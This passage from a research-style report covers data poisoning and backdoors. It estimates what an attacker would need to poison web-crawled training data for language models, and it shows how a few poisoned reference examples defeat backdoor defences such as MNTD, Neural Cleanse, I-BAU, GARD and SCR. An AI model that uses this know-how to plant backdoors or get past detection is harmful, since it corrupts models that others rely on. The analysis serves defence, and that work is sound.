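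The product, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, is about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker who posts blindly would have to try about 190,000 pages. An attacker who tries only pages with comments can leave out the first factor and would need to try about 6,300. The true numbers are probably higher, since many sites block automated posting in ways that can't be seen in a saved page. The estimates also depend on one developer's published filters, and other companies' filters may be stricter.

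The filters did little to separate poisoned comments from original ones. They passed pages with the original comments 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with poisoned ones. The same team found that text in automated advertisements never reaches the training set, because the usual crawlers save a page before its advertisements load.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the difference to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the bias in fine-tuning, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments larger models kept more of the backdoor. Clean training may weaken a general preference more easily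 than a response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data, but the two teams also used different models, poison and measures of success.

### Campaigns to feed bad data to crawlers

Some people are openly trying to put bad data into training sets. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reported in January on Poison Fountain, a project started by people who work in AI development. It asks website owners to link to pages of false or harmful information made for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The project aims to weaken the models and draw attention to their vulnerability. Nobody appears to have shown that it has changed any model.

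The finding about 250 documents says little about a campaign like this, because Souly and colleagues planted a specific response to a specific trigger. General damage depends on the poisoned share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares ε of corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matching clean models. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

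Δ ≈ C·εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Whatever their values, the damage shrinks as the poisoned share falls. A campaign that supplies a few hundred thousand pages out of many billions would probably do little general harm, unless it concentrated on a subject that few other pages cover.

Propaganda sometimes concentrates in that way. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl for material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes in bulk. The lab considers the network almost certainly meant to influence language models. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site, up from 37 a year earlier. The contamination is documented, but no one has shown what it did to a model. The open model that the lab tested, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data up to December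 2023, before most of the pages existed.

The lab did find older propaganda in that model. When given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times. The test shows that the article was in the training data, but not whether it changed the model's answers to ordinary questions. The model couldn't reproduce anything from a different Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The crawler saved empty pages from a Chinese network's sites because their text loads only in a browser.

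Some reports of "poisoned training data" don't concern training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who falsely claimed on a web page to be the world's best hot-dog-eating technology journalist. Leading chatbots repeated the claims within 24 hours. Developers don't retrain models that fast, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page through live web search. A dataset collected later could still include the page.

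### Annotators, vendors, other models and shared copies

There is much less evidence about people who are paid to supply or label data. Souly and colleagues mention that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but add that it is less well studied how feasible this is. The label-flipping attack by Jha and colleagues shows, under laboratory conditions, what colluding annotators could achieve, but in practice they would also have to be assigned the right images. If they labelled a random tenth of the images, they would see only about 150 of the 1,500 they wanted to mislabel, and would have to redesign the attack around the images they received. An annotation company that handled the whole dataset wouldn't have this problem.

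Anonymous volunteers present a similar risk. In Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, visitors vote for the better of two answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that such rankings could be manipulated without bot protection and other defences. Datasets that use these votes to label answers as good or bad have the same weakness.

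Models increasingly label or filter outside data, and a poisoned model can pass its errors on to that data. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, replacing 1,000 training images made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. If a group used this filter to clean its data, an attacker could choose which harmless pictures get removed.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed both gibberish and repeated instructions but left in about two thirds of the planted claims about companies. The rewritten claims would also be harder to trace, because a search for the attacker's wording would not find them.

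A dataset drawn from another can inherit its wrong or poisoned examples. LAION-Aesthetics, a smaller image collection, comes almost entirely from one of the large LAION lists, so an expired domain in the larger list can affect both. Someone who downloads only the smaller one may not know where to look for warnings.

Publishers can also alter their own data. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, regularly releases its posts as a public dataset. According to the notes to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), an unofficial copy that users maintain, the company began planting false entries with the June 2025 release. Each file that users checked contained an invented question and answer, one of them about a nonexistent version of a database program. The company called the posts a watermark and said they were meant to discourage reuse.

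The posts were apparently meant to protect the data rather than to change how a model behaves, so they are not quite poison in the sense used here. But anyone training a model would still receive false text, and the publisher's hash would match because the false text was part of the official file. In their notes, the volunteers also accuse the company of quietly changing its published hashes after updates. When they published the December 2025 release, they had seen no planted posts in it.

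### Drawing a reference set from the pool

Suppose a research group builds its reference set by drawing n examples at random from one of these datasets, and a share p of the dataset is poisoned. By the formula given earlier, the probability that the reference set contains no poisoned examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. On average, it contains np poisoned examples.

| Poisoned share p | n = 100 | n = 300 | n = 1,000 |
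|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 3% | 5% | 0.01% | practically zero |

The 37% appears twice because the average number of poisoned examples is one in both cases. With that average, a sample is more likely than not to contain at least one. The formula also works for honest mistakes if p is the share of wrong labels.

An attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60. At that rate, even a sample of 1,000 examples would probably contain no poison. Poison making up only 0.00016% of the training tokens backdoored Souly and colleagues' largest model. If the share of documents is similar, a sample of 1,000 documents has about a 99.8% chance of containing no poison. Researchers could therefore draw a clean reference set from a dataset that produces a backdoored model, so finding no poison in the sample is almost no evidence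 that the dataset is safe to train on.

If 3% of the labels are flipped, as in Jha and colleagues' attack, a sample of 100 would contain three flipped labels on average, and only one sample in twenty would contain none. Larger samples are more useful for most purposes, but they are more likely to include a bad example. For a 95% chance of drawing 1,000 examples without any poison, the poisoned share of the dataset can be no more than about 0.005%, which is two or three images in 50,000.

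However, few groups draw a purely random sample. Many take the same number of examples from each class, which makes them more likely to include poisoned examples if the attacker has poisoned a rare class. If 25 of 50,000 images are poisoned, all in a class of 500 images, a random sample of 300 has an 86% chance of including none of them. If the group instead takes 30 images from each of ten classes, 30 come from the class that is 5% poisoned, and the chance of including no poisoned images falls to 21%.

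Choosing a source for its good reputation can also make poisoning more likely, because attackers know which sources people trust. If an attacker poisoned the full 6.5% of articles that Carlini and colleagues calculated for a snapshot of English Wikipedia, a random sample of 100 articles from that snapshot would have about a 0.1% chance of containing no poisoned articles.

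## How defences use trusted data and what a few bad examples do to them

A reference set drawn from outside data can easily contain one or two bad examples, and the harm they do depends on how the defence uses the set. Yi Zeng and colleagues measured the harm for five defences that were either the best of their kind at the time or common baselines. Zeng had also led the papers that introduced two of the five.

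### Clean images and altered copies

One of those two is a detector that checks individual images for traces of a trigger (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021, *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*). It uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Colours in photographs mostly change gradually, so the coarse waves carry most of the image. A pasted square has sharp edges, and blending in a second picture makes neighbouring pixels differ more than usual. Both kinds of trigger leave an excess of fine waves, even when they are hard to see.

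The defender builds the detector in four steps:

1. Collect clean images.
2. Make an altered copy of each one by adding a white or coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow or a faint second picture. These changes stand in for the real trigger, which the defender has never seen.
3. Transform the originals and the copies into waves, and train a classifier to tell them apart.
4. Run the classifier on the suspect images and reject those that it classes as altered.

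The detector caught, on average, 98.5% of images with triggers it had not seen in training. But all its training data comes from the reference set, and the method assumes that every original image in that set is unaltered. If one of them carries the attacker's trigger, the detector is trained on an image that contains the trigger but is labelled "clean".

The reference images also have to resemble the images under inspection. A detector trained on German road signs wrongly flagged about 12% of clean road signs, going by the accuracies in the paper. When trained on CIFAR-10 instead, it still caught nearly all the triggers on road signs, but it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs, even though the CIFAR-10 images were themselves clean.

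### Shadow models

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents MNTD, a method that checks a whole model for backdoors, also called Trojans, instead of inspecting single images. MNTD doesn't need the model's training data or internal numbers. It only needs to send the model inputs and read its answers.

The defender first trains thousands of small "shadow models" for the same task. Half are trained on the reference set as it is, as examples of benign models. For each of the others, the defender picks a random trigger and target class, poisons between 5% and 50% of a copy of the reference set, and trains the model on that copy. The defender then sends the same ten inputs to every shadow model and trains a separate classifier to identify the backdoored models from their outputs. This training also adjusts the ten inputs to make the outputs as informative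 as possible. Finally, the defender sends the adjusted inputs to the suspect model and uses the classifier to predict from its outputs whether it has a backdoor.

The reference set in these experiments was 2% of the size of the original training set, so the shadow models were poor. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39%, compared with 61% for the models under inspection. MNTD still detected backdoored models well, with an average AUC above 97%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one, so random guessing would give 50%.

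A few poisoned images in the reference set can give every "benign" shadow model a backdoor. The classifier then learns from these mislabelled models that the backdoor is normal. If the suspect model has the same backdoor, its answers will look benign.

### Finding a trigger and unlearning it

The next two defences repair a model. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, first searches for the trigger. For each class, the defender looks for a patch that makes the model predict that class when pasted onto clean images. A backdoor is a shortcut to its target class, so an effective patch for that class should be unusually easy to find. The defender then pastes the recovered patch onto some of the reference images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them, which teaches it to ignore the patch.

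I-BAU, the other defence from Yi Zeng's earlier work, combines the search and the repair. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write the task as a contest between a pattern δ and the model's internal numbers θ:

min over θ of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the reference images and their labels, and the loss L is large when the model gives the labelled class a low probability. The inner part finds the single pattern, no larger than C, that increases the loss most when added to every reference image. The outer part changes the model so that the loss stays low even with this pattern added. Defences against evasion attacks are similar, but use a separate pattern for each image. Here all the images share one pattern because a backdoor trigger has to work on any image.

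Neural Cleanse is a special case in which the defender solves the inner and outer problems separately. The I-BAU team tried simply alternating between the two, using an existing method for finding shared patterns, but attack success fell slowly and erratically and varied widely across 20 runs. I-BAU's updates therefore account for how the most damaging pattern changes whenever the model does.

Both repairs treat the labels yᵢ as correct, so a poisoned reference image with the attacker's label strengthens the backdoor, as it does in ordinary fine-tuning.

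### Weighting training examples

MW-Net deals with wrong labels in the training data rather than backdoors. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, train a classifier on all the data, but give each example a weight between 0 and 1. A small second network sets the weight from the example's current loss. The reference set steers this second network through a loop:

1. Update a trial copy of the classifier on a batch of training examples, using the current weights.
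2. Measure the trial copy's loss on the trusted images.
3. Adjust the weighting network to reduce that loss.
4. Update the real classifier with the new weights.

Training on example j changes the classifier's parameters in a direction gⱼ, and training on the trusted images changes them, on average, in a direction ḡ. If the dot product ḡ·gⱼ is positive, training on example j also helps on the trusted images, and step 3 tends to raise the weight of examples with a similar loss; if it is negative, step 3 tends to lower their weight. When Shu and colleagues replaced 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels at random, an ordinary classifier reached 68.1% accuracy, while MW-Net with 1,000 correctly labelled reference images reached 89.3%.

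Wrong labels in the reference set turn ḡ away from the right direction. Random errors push it in different directions and partly cancel, so a moderate number may do limited harm, but errors that all relabel stop signs as speed-limit signs would not cancel.

### The contamination test

Zeng and colleagues ran each of the five defences twice, once with a pure reference set and once with some bad examples mixed in. The bad examples were randomly mislabelled images for MW-Net and, for the other four defences, images poisoned with the simple pasted trigger from *BadNets*, the kind of attack those defences were meant to stop.

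| Defence | What the score measures | No defence, or guessing | Pure set | Bad examples added | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught (higher is better) | 50% | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | AUC (higher is better) | 50% | 99.92% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after repair (lower is better) | 97.4% | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% |
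| I-BAU | Attack success after repair (lower is better) | 97.4% | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy (higher is better) | 69.99% | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% |

Four of the five defences lost much or most of their value when between 0.8% and 3% of the reference set was poisoned. I-BAU failed at 0.8%, the detector and MNTD at exactly 1%, and Neural Cleanse at 3%. The fifth, MW-Net, lost about nine points of accuracy at 20%. The paper's abstract describes a dramatic deterioration with less than 1% of poisoned points, but only I-BAU failed below that level.

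MW-Net did much better than the summary suggests. It kept more than half of its improvement over an undefended classifier (11.9 of 21.2 points), even though 20% of the training labels in this test were also wrong, which made the "trusted" images no more reliable than the data they were supposed to correct. Random errors cancelling out would explain this, and so would the design of the weighting network, which uses only an example's loss, so a bad reference image can't single out particular training examples for a high weight.

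The two repair methods, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse, were tested against the same attack on the same German road signs, so their scores are directly comparable. I-BAU did better than Neural Cleanse when the reference set was clean but worse when it was contaminated, even though I-BAU received about a quarter as many poisoned images. The researchers attribute this to I-BAU adding its trial pattern to fewer reference images, which leaves fewer examples to counteract the poison. That explanation is hard to reconcile with I-BAU's published formula, which adds the pattern to every image, though the code may work differently.

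The detector's fall to 3.11% is the most striking result and also the least certain. That is far worse than guessing, so the detector had apparently learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a clean image. It learned from only 100 reference images, while the main CIFAR-10 experiment in the original paper used all 50,000 training images. A single bad example among 50,000 might do much less.

Zeng and colleagues also repeated four of the tests with reference sets drawn at random from poisoned data. MNTD did no better than guessing against two kinds of trigger. Across five kinds of trigger, Neural Cleanse left attack success at 59–71%, and I-BAU left it at 93–99%, about the same as no defence. The detector caught between 0.2% and 53% of the poisoned images, depending on the trigger. On the *BadNets* trigger it caught 45%, with about five bad images in its reference set of 100, given the 5% poisoning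 rate. In the earlier test, a single bad image reportedly reduced its score to 3.11%. More poison shouldn't do less harm, so the 3.11% figure probably depends heavily on which images were drawn or on how the detector was trained. The detector's score with a pure set also differed between the two tests, at 99.95% and 89.27%.

Apart from these random draws, the study tried only one level of contamination for each defence. I-BAU might already fail with three poisoned images in 1,000, and Neural Cleanse might cope with ten. The study also didn't test the four backdoor defences with some common kinds of bad example in their reference sets, such as honest labelling mistakes or correctly labelled poison like that of *Narcissus*, which is the kind a human checker is most likely to miss. Nor did it test a reference set contaminated by one attacker on a model backdoored by another. Those poisoned images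 wouldn't reinforce the existing backdoor, but they might add a new one.

### Later tests

No later study appears to have repeated the test on the same five defences. The closest is an experiment in *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) on a newer repair method for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions and can classify an image by choosing the best-fitting caption. GARD takes a clean image and finds two changes that most alter the model's internal description of it, one spread faintly over the whole picture and one confined to a patch. It then trains the model to keep its internal descriptions of the changed images close to that of the original, while still matching the original with its caption.

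The reference set had 20,000 images, 20 for each of 1,000 classes. The attacker's target class was "mushroom". The researchers added poisoned images of other things, with the trigger and the label "mushroom", and repaired the model again:

| Poisoned images added | Share of the whole set | Share of the "mushroom" images | Attack success after repair | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.82% | 61.01% |
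| 1 | 0.005% | 4.8% | 19.03% | 60.73% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 9.1% | 68.68% | 60.14% |
| 5 | 0.025% | 20% | 83.08% | 60.59% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 33% | 87.28% | 60.47% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 50% | 98.80% | 60.62% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 83% | 99.95% | 60.79% |

Two poisoned images in 20,000, a far smaller share than any in the earlier test, undid most of the repair. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so a defender who measured only that would think the repair had worked. Wang, Cai and colleagues suggest that the poisoned images reinforce the backdoor during the repair. GARD may make this worse because it treats the model's description of each reference image as correct, and for a poisoned image that description is "mushroom".

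The poisoned share of the whole set is a poor guide to the danger, because all the poisoned images have the same label and that class has only 20 clean images to counteract them. When the researchers removed all 20 mushroom images from an unpoisoned set, the repair still worked, with attack success at 0.03%. Leaving out the target class would therefore remove any dirty-label poison with little effect on the repair, but a defender doesn't know which class to leave out. The contamination results cover one attack on one version of CLIP and don't include a range across repeated runs, so the exact figures for one and two poisoned images may not hold elsewhere.

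*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) is a possible counterexample. For defences that need clean data, it used a subset separated from a poisoned training set, and it reports results comparable to those with truly clean images. The experiment tests the separation and the defences together, so it doesn't show how much poisoned data the defences can tolerate on their own.

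### SCR, a recent detector

SCR, the detector that Yang and colleagues proposed, depends on its reference set at more points than the frequency detector does. It also looks for poisoned images in a training set, but compares each image with clean images of the same class:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the suspect data, and use one of its internal layers to turn every image into a list of numbers h, called its features.
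2. For each suspect image, find the mixture of same-class reference images whose features come closest to h. The weights αⱼ of the mixture can't be negative and must add up to 1. They minimise ‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖², where the last term discourages relying on a single reference image.
3. Subtract the mixture from h. The remainder, called the residual, is whatever the clean images couldn't account for.
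4. In each class, look for a direction in which many residuals shift together. An unusual photograph can have a large residual too, but poisoned images share a trigger and so tend to shift the same way. Continue only with classes whose shift is much larger than is typical.
5. Score each image in those classes by how far its residual points in the shared direction, and flag the images whose scores exceed a limit.

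To set the limit, SCR scores the reference images too, reconstructing each one from the others in its class. The limit for a class with m reference images is

limit = mean + t·s·√(1 + 1/m),

where s is the standard deviation of the reference scores and t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in small samples. The default is a one-sided 1% limit, which a new clean image should exceed only 1% of the time.

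With 30 reference images per class, SCR caught an average of 99.7% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and at least 99.8% on two datasets with more classes. False alarms averaged 1.96% on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.5% on the others. These averages cover twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets. SCR's lowest detection rate was 98.2%, while each of the eight competing detectors missed most or all of the poisoned images in at least one case. Retraining on the images left after SCR's filtering brought average attack success below 1% on every dataset.

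When the researchers replaced the mixture in step 2 with the single closest reference image, detection fell to 18% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the other two datasets. Without the comparison of classes in step 4, false alarms rose to between 47% and 63%.

The false alarms average 1.96% across the dataset, but they are concentrated in the classes SCR finds suspicious, because it filters only those. If SCR correctly singles out one class of about 5,000 clean images, 1.96% of the whole dataset is roughly a fifth of that class, although the limit was meant to remove only 1%. This may be because SCR fits the shared direction to the suspect images, so even clean ones can score higher along it than reference images that weren't used to choose it. Yang and colleagues give this explanation only for the false alarm rates of 47–63% without the comparison of classes, but the same effect could occur within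 a suspicious class.

All these results come from pure reference sets. The main text reports no test with a contaminated set and mentions none when it describes the appendices. The formula for the limit does allow a rough prediction of the effect of contamination.

### How one bad score raises the limit

Suppose a class has 30 clean reference images whose scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For m = 30, t is 2.46 and √(1 + 1/30) is 1.017, so the limit is about 2.5. A poisoned training image with a score of 10 is far above that limit.

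Now replace one of the reference images with a poisoned one that also scores 10. The mean rises only to 0.33, but the standard deviation more than doubles, to 2.1, and the limit becomes 0.33 + 2.5 × 2.1, or about 5.5. With more replacements it keeps rising. (The last column uses the median in place of the mean, and is explained below.)

| Poisoned scores among the 30 | Mean | Standard deviation | Limit | Limit based on the median |
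|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 3.6 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 3.9 | 11.4 | 3.5 |

With one bad reference image, the detector still catches poisoned images that score 10, but it now misses those that score between 2.5 and 5.5. With four, it also misses those that score 10. If the dataset has ten classes and the other nine are clean, four bad images out of 300 leave the reference set 98.7% pure, yet the detector misses poisoned images at all of these scores in the class the attacker chose.

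Most of the rise comes from the standard deviation, which squares each score's distance from the mean. A score of 10 adds about as much to the sum of squares as 100 ordinary scores would, and the set has only 29 ordinary scores. A larger reference set would reduce the effect of a single bad image, but it wouldn't help if the share of bad images stayed the same.

In SCR itself, poisoned reference images would do harm before the limit applies. They join the mixtures in step 2, where they can help reconstruct poisoned training images. The residuals of those training images would then lose part of the trigger's effect, which would lower the images' scores. If the scores fell far enough, the class might not look suspicious in step 4, and SCR would never filter it.

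Two poisoned reference images might be harder to notice than one. SCR reconstructs each reference image from the others, so a single poisoned image gets a high score because none of the others resemble it. With a pair, SCR can partly reconstruct each poisoned image from the other, which would lower both scores and keep the limit down. But SCR would also reconstruct the poisoned training images better with the pair. Nobody has measured how these effects combine.

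### Why repair needs so little poison

Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and GARD set no limit when they repair a model, yet they are at least as sensitive. This is partly because, in the usual training loss, an image pushes up the score of its labelled class with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that class, so an image that the model confidently gets right has little effect.

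Suppose a reference set has 1,000 images, 8 of them poisoned, as in the I-BAU test, and the repair has nearly succeeded. The model gives the correct class 99% probability on each of the 992 clean images, even with the trial pattern added, and gives the attacker's class only 1% on the 8 poisoned images. The clean images then push with a total strength of 992 × 0.01, or 9.9, and the poisoned ones with 8 × 0.99, or 7.9. The poisoned images are less than 1% of the set but supply 44% of the push, and they all push towards the same wrong association, while the clean images push towards many different classes. The poisoned images' push to restore the backdoor therefore grows as the repair gets closer to removing it.

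These probabilities are illustrative, and real training is more complicated. But the example fits the results for GARD, where two images undid most of a repair involving 20,000 images.

### Whether robust statistics would help

A robust statistic changes little when a few values are extreme. The median is the standard example. If one of 30 scores changes from 0 to 10, or to 10,000, the median barely moves. The corresponding measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve.

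The last column of the table uses the median and MAD in place of the mean and standard deviation, assuming the clean scores follow a bell curve. With five poisoned scores out of 30, the limit is about 3.5 instead of 11.4, and the detector still catches images that score 10. This protection lasts until nearly half the scores are bad. SCR already uses the median and MAD to compare classes in step 4, but not to set the limit within a class. Changing the formula there would take a line or two of code.

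A trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores, offers less protection. Dropping three scores at each end protects against three poisoned scores but not a fourth. The trimming also has to apply to the standard deviation. If there is one bad score and only the mean is trimmed, the mean returns to 0 but the standard deviation stays inflated at 2.1, which still puts the limit at 5.2.

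Robust limits have drawbacks when the reference set is pure. With 30 bell-shaped scores, the MAD's estimate of the spread is typically off by about 21%, compared with 13% for the standard deviation, so the false-alarm rate becomes less predictable. Real scores may also have a long tail of unusual but clean photographs. The MAD largely ignores that tail, so the limit would be too low and the detector would flag more clean images. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for a defender who can't be sure of the reference set, because missing the poison is usually worse than losing some good photographs.

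But a median only repairs the threshold. SCR can still use a poisoned reference image in its mixtures, and MNTD can still train its "benign" shadow models on backdoored data. A median doesn't apply to the frequency detector, which learns its boundary from labelled examples rather than from a list of scores.

Repair methods could adapt trimming by ignoring the reference images with the highest loss, but early in the repair this would keep the poisoned images and discard the ones that drive the repair. A backdoored model already assigns the attacker's class to images with the trigger, so the poisoned reference images have almost no loss. The highest losses belong to clean images with the trial pattern added, which are the ones the repair relies on. Late in the repair, the poisoned images have the higher losses, and trimming might then remove them, but only if the repair has got that far despite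 them.

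## How errors in a test set distort robustness scores

A bad example in a test set changes only the model's score, whereas a poisoned image in a repair set changes the model itself. The bad example causes harm when somebody uses that score to choose a model or a defence. Most measurements so far concern accidental labelling mistakes.

### How many test labels are wrong

The best-known count comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). The researchers searched ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio with confident learning, a method that uses a trained model's predictions to flag suspicious labels. Five paid online workers then judged each flagged label, or a sample of them in the largest sets. The researchers counted a label as an error when fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

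On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the candidates. This put the average error rate at 3.3% or more, since the method misses some errors. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they confirmed 2,916 errors among the 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set. In CIFAR-10, they confirmed only 54 errors among 10,000 images.

Experts then examined a random sample of the ImageNet images that the method had not flagged, and found problems with 16% of the labels. The true ImageNet rate may therefore be nearer 20% than 6%. But in more than half of the problem cases, the image fitted both the recorded label and another one.

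Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set with seven trained annotators, who drew a box around every object that stood out. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the pictures showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The 12% figure excludes pictures whose original label is one of several correct ones. Excluding such pictures from the 2021 experts' results too gives about 9%, so the two audits disagree less than they first seem to.

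Many robustness tests use naturally difficult photographs instead of an attacker. To build one, researchers often collect images that existing models get wrong, but this also picks up images that the models classified correctly and the dataset mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect with 66 classifiers and the new ImageNet labels. All 66 were marked wrong on the same 1,892 images, and 61% of those images were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. A mislabelled image was about twelve times as likely as a correctly labelled one to end up in this group.

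| Test set | Wrong labels, 2021 audit | Wrong labels, later audits |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.15% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, 100 classes) | 5.85% | – |
| ImageNet validation set | 5.83% | about 12% |
| ImageNet-A (natural images that fooled a model) | – | about 10% |
| ImageNet-Hard (images that a model failed in every crop) | – | 36–44% |

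The last two rows are from Guo's audit and are less certain than the others because they rely partly or wholly on one annotator. ImageNet-A shows that choosing hard images for a test set doesn't have to bring in more errors. Its builders had people pick out clear pictures of single objects, and its error rate is no higher than ImageNet's.

Some errors are missing labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that a more thorough annotation of images from KITTI, a driving dataset, raised the number of labelled objects from 39,597 to 63,348. Part of the increase comes from areas deliberately left out of the original labels. A detector that correctly finds an unlabelled car may lose points for a false alarm.

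### Whether corrected labels change the ranking

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. The order changed substantially only on the 1,428 images that the workers had relabelled. On these images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

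The researchers suggest that large networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. That may be true, but their selection of images probably exaggerates the effect. An image entered this group because the prediction of the network ResNet-50 differed from its label and the workers chose the prediction. Similar networks therefore had an advantage. On a more ordinary mixture of images, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 only if the share of these relabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

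Later corrections have also changed scores more than rankings. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when Guo accepted the new labels as well as the old ones. With only the new labels, and without the images that had no valid class, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. No model in the top ten moved more than two places.

Correcting the answers in a test set can change conclusions about robustness. "Effective robustness" is how much better models do on a hard test than their ordinary accuracy would predict. For 22 models that match images with text, corrected answers raised it on ImageNet-Hard from −3.7 to +2.1 points, so the models went from doing worse than predicted to doing better. But many of those corrections came from two AI judges. On the half of the test that people had relabelled, the figure rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative.

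### The effect on robust accuracy

Let e be the share of test examples with a wrong label, and r the model's robust accuracy on the correctly labelled ones. Let w be the share of mislabelled examples on which the model, while under attack, gives the recorded wrong answer. The correctly labelled examples contribute (1 − e)·r to the score and the others contribute e·w, so

measured robust accuracy = (1 − e)·r + e·w.

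Suppose 5.8% of the labels are wrong, as in the 2021 count for ImageNet. Model A has a robust accuracy of 60% on correctly labelled images and matches 2% of the wrong labels. Model B has 59% and matches 30%.

- Model A scores 0.942 × 60% + 0.058 × 2% = 56.6%.
- Model B scores 0.942 × 59% + 0.058 × 30% = 57.3%.

Model B scores higher, although model A is more robust on the correctly labelled examples. Both scores are also too low, and even a perfect model would score only 94.2%.

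In general, B overtakes A when

w_B − w_A > (r_A − r_B)·(1 − e)/e.

If 5.8% of labels are wrong, B can make up a one-point deficit by matching the wrong labels about 16 percentage points more often than A does. If 12% are wrong, a difference of about 7 points is enough. In CIFAR-10, where 0.54% are wrong, B would need a difference of 184 points, which is impossible, so wrong labels there can reverse only leads of about half a point or less.

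The accuracies that Volkov and colleagues published show that w can be as high as 30% for ordinary images. EVA-02, their strongest model, gave the original label on about 43,940 images. At most 42,570 of those images can have been correctly labelled, so the model gave the wrong label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabelled images in this comparison, which makes w at least 33%. The same calculation gives at least 20% for two other networks. These models had presumably learned ImageNet's labelling patterns from its training set.

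An attack should lower w, because it pushes the model away from the recorded label whether or not that label is correct. Nobody seems to have measured by how much. If B matched 15% of the wrong labels instead of 30%, it would score 56.4% and A would stay ahead. The ranking could therefore reverse on ImageNet, but probably only between models whose scores were already close.

### Counting only the examples a model first gets right

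Some studies report how often an evasion attack succeeds on images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Wrong labels distort this figure less. If the model recognises a stop sign that is mislabelled as a warning sign, the image counts as an initial error and is left out of the calculation. It is included only if the model also classifies it as a warning sign before the attack.

Suppose both models get 90% of the correctly labelled images right before the attack. Before the attack, A matches 10% of the wrong labels and B matches 40%. (Both figures have to be at least as high as they are under attack.)

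| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, correct labels only | 60.0% | 59.0% | A |
| Robust accuracy, as measured | 56.6% | 57.3% | B |
| Attack success, correct labels only | 33.3% | 34.4% | A |
| Attack success, as measured | 33.7% | 34.2% | A |

The measured attack success rates are within half a percentage point of the true ones and rank the models correctly, but each model is now tested on a different set of images. A model that classifies only 50% of images correctly, and 45% under attack, would have an attack success rate of just 10%. Researchers therefore need to report clean accuracy alongside the attack success rate.

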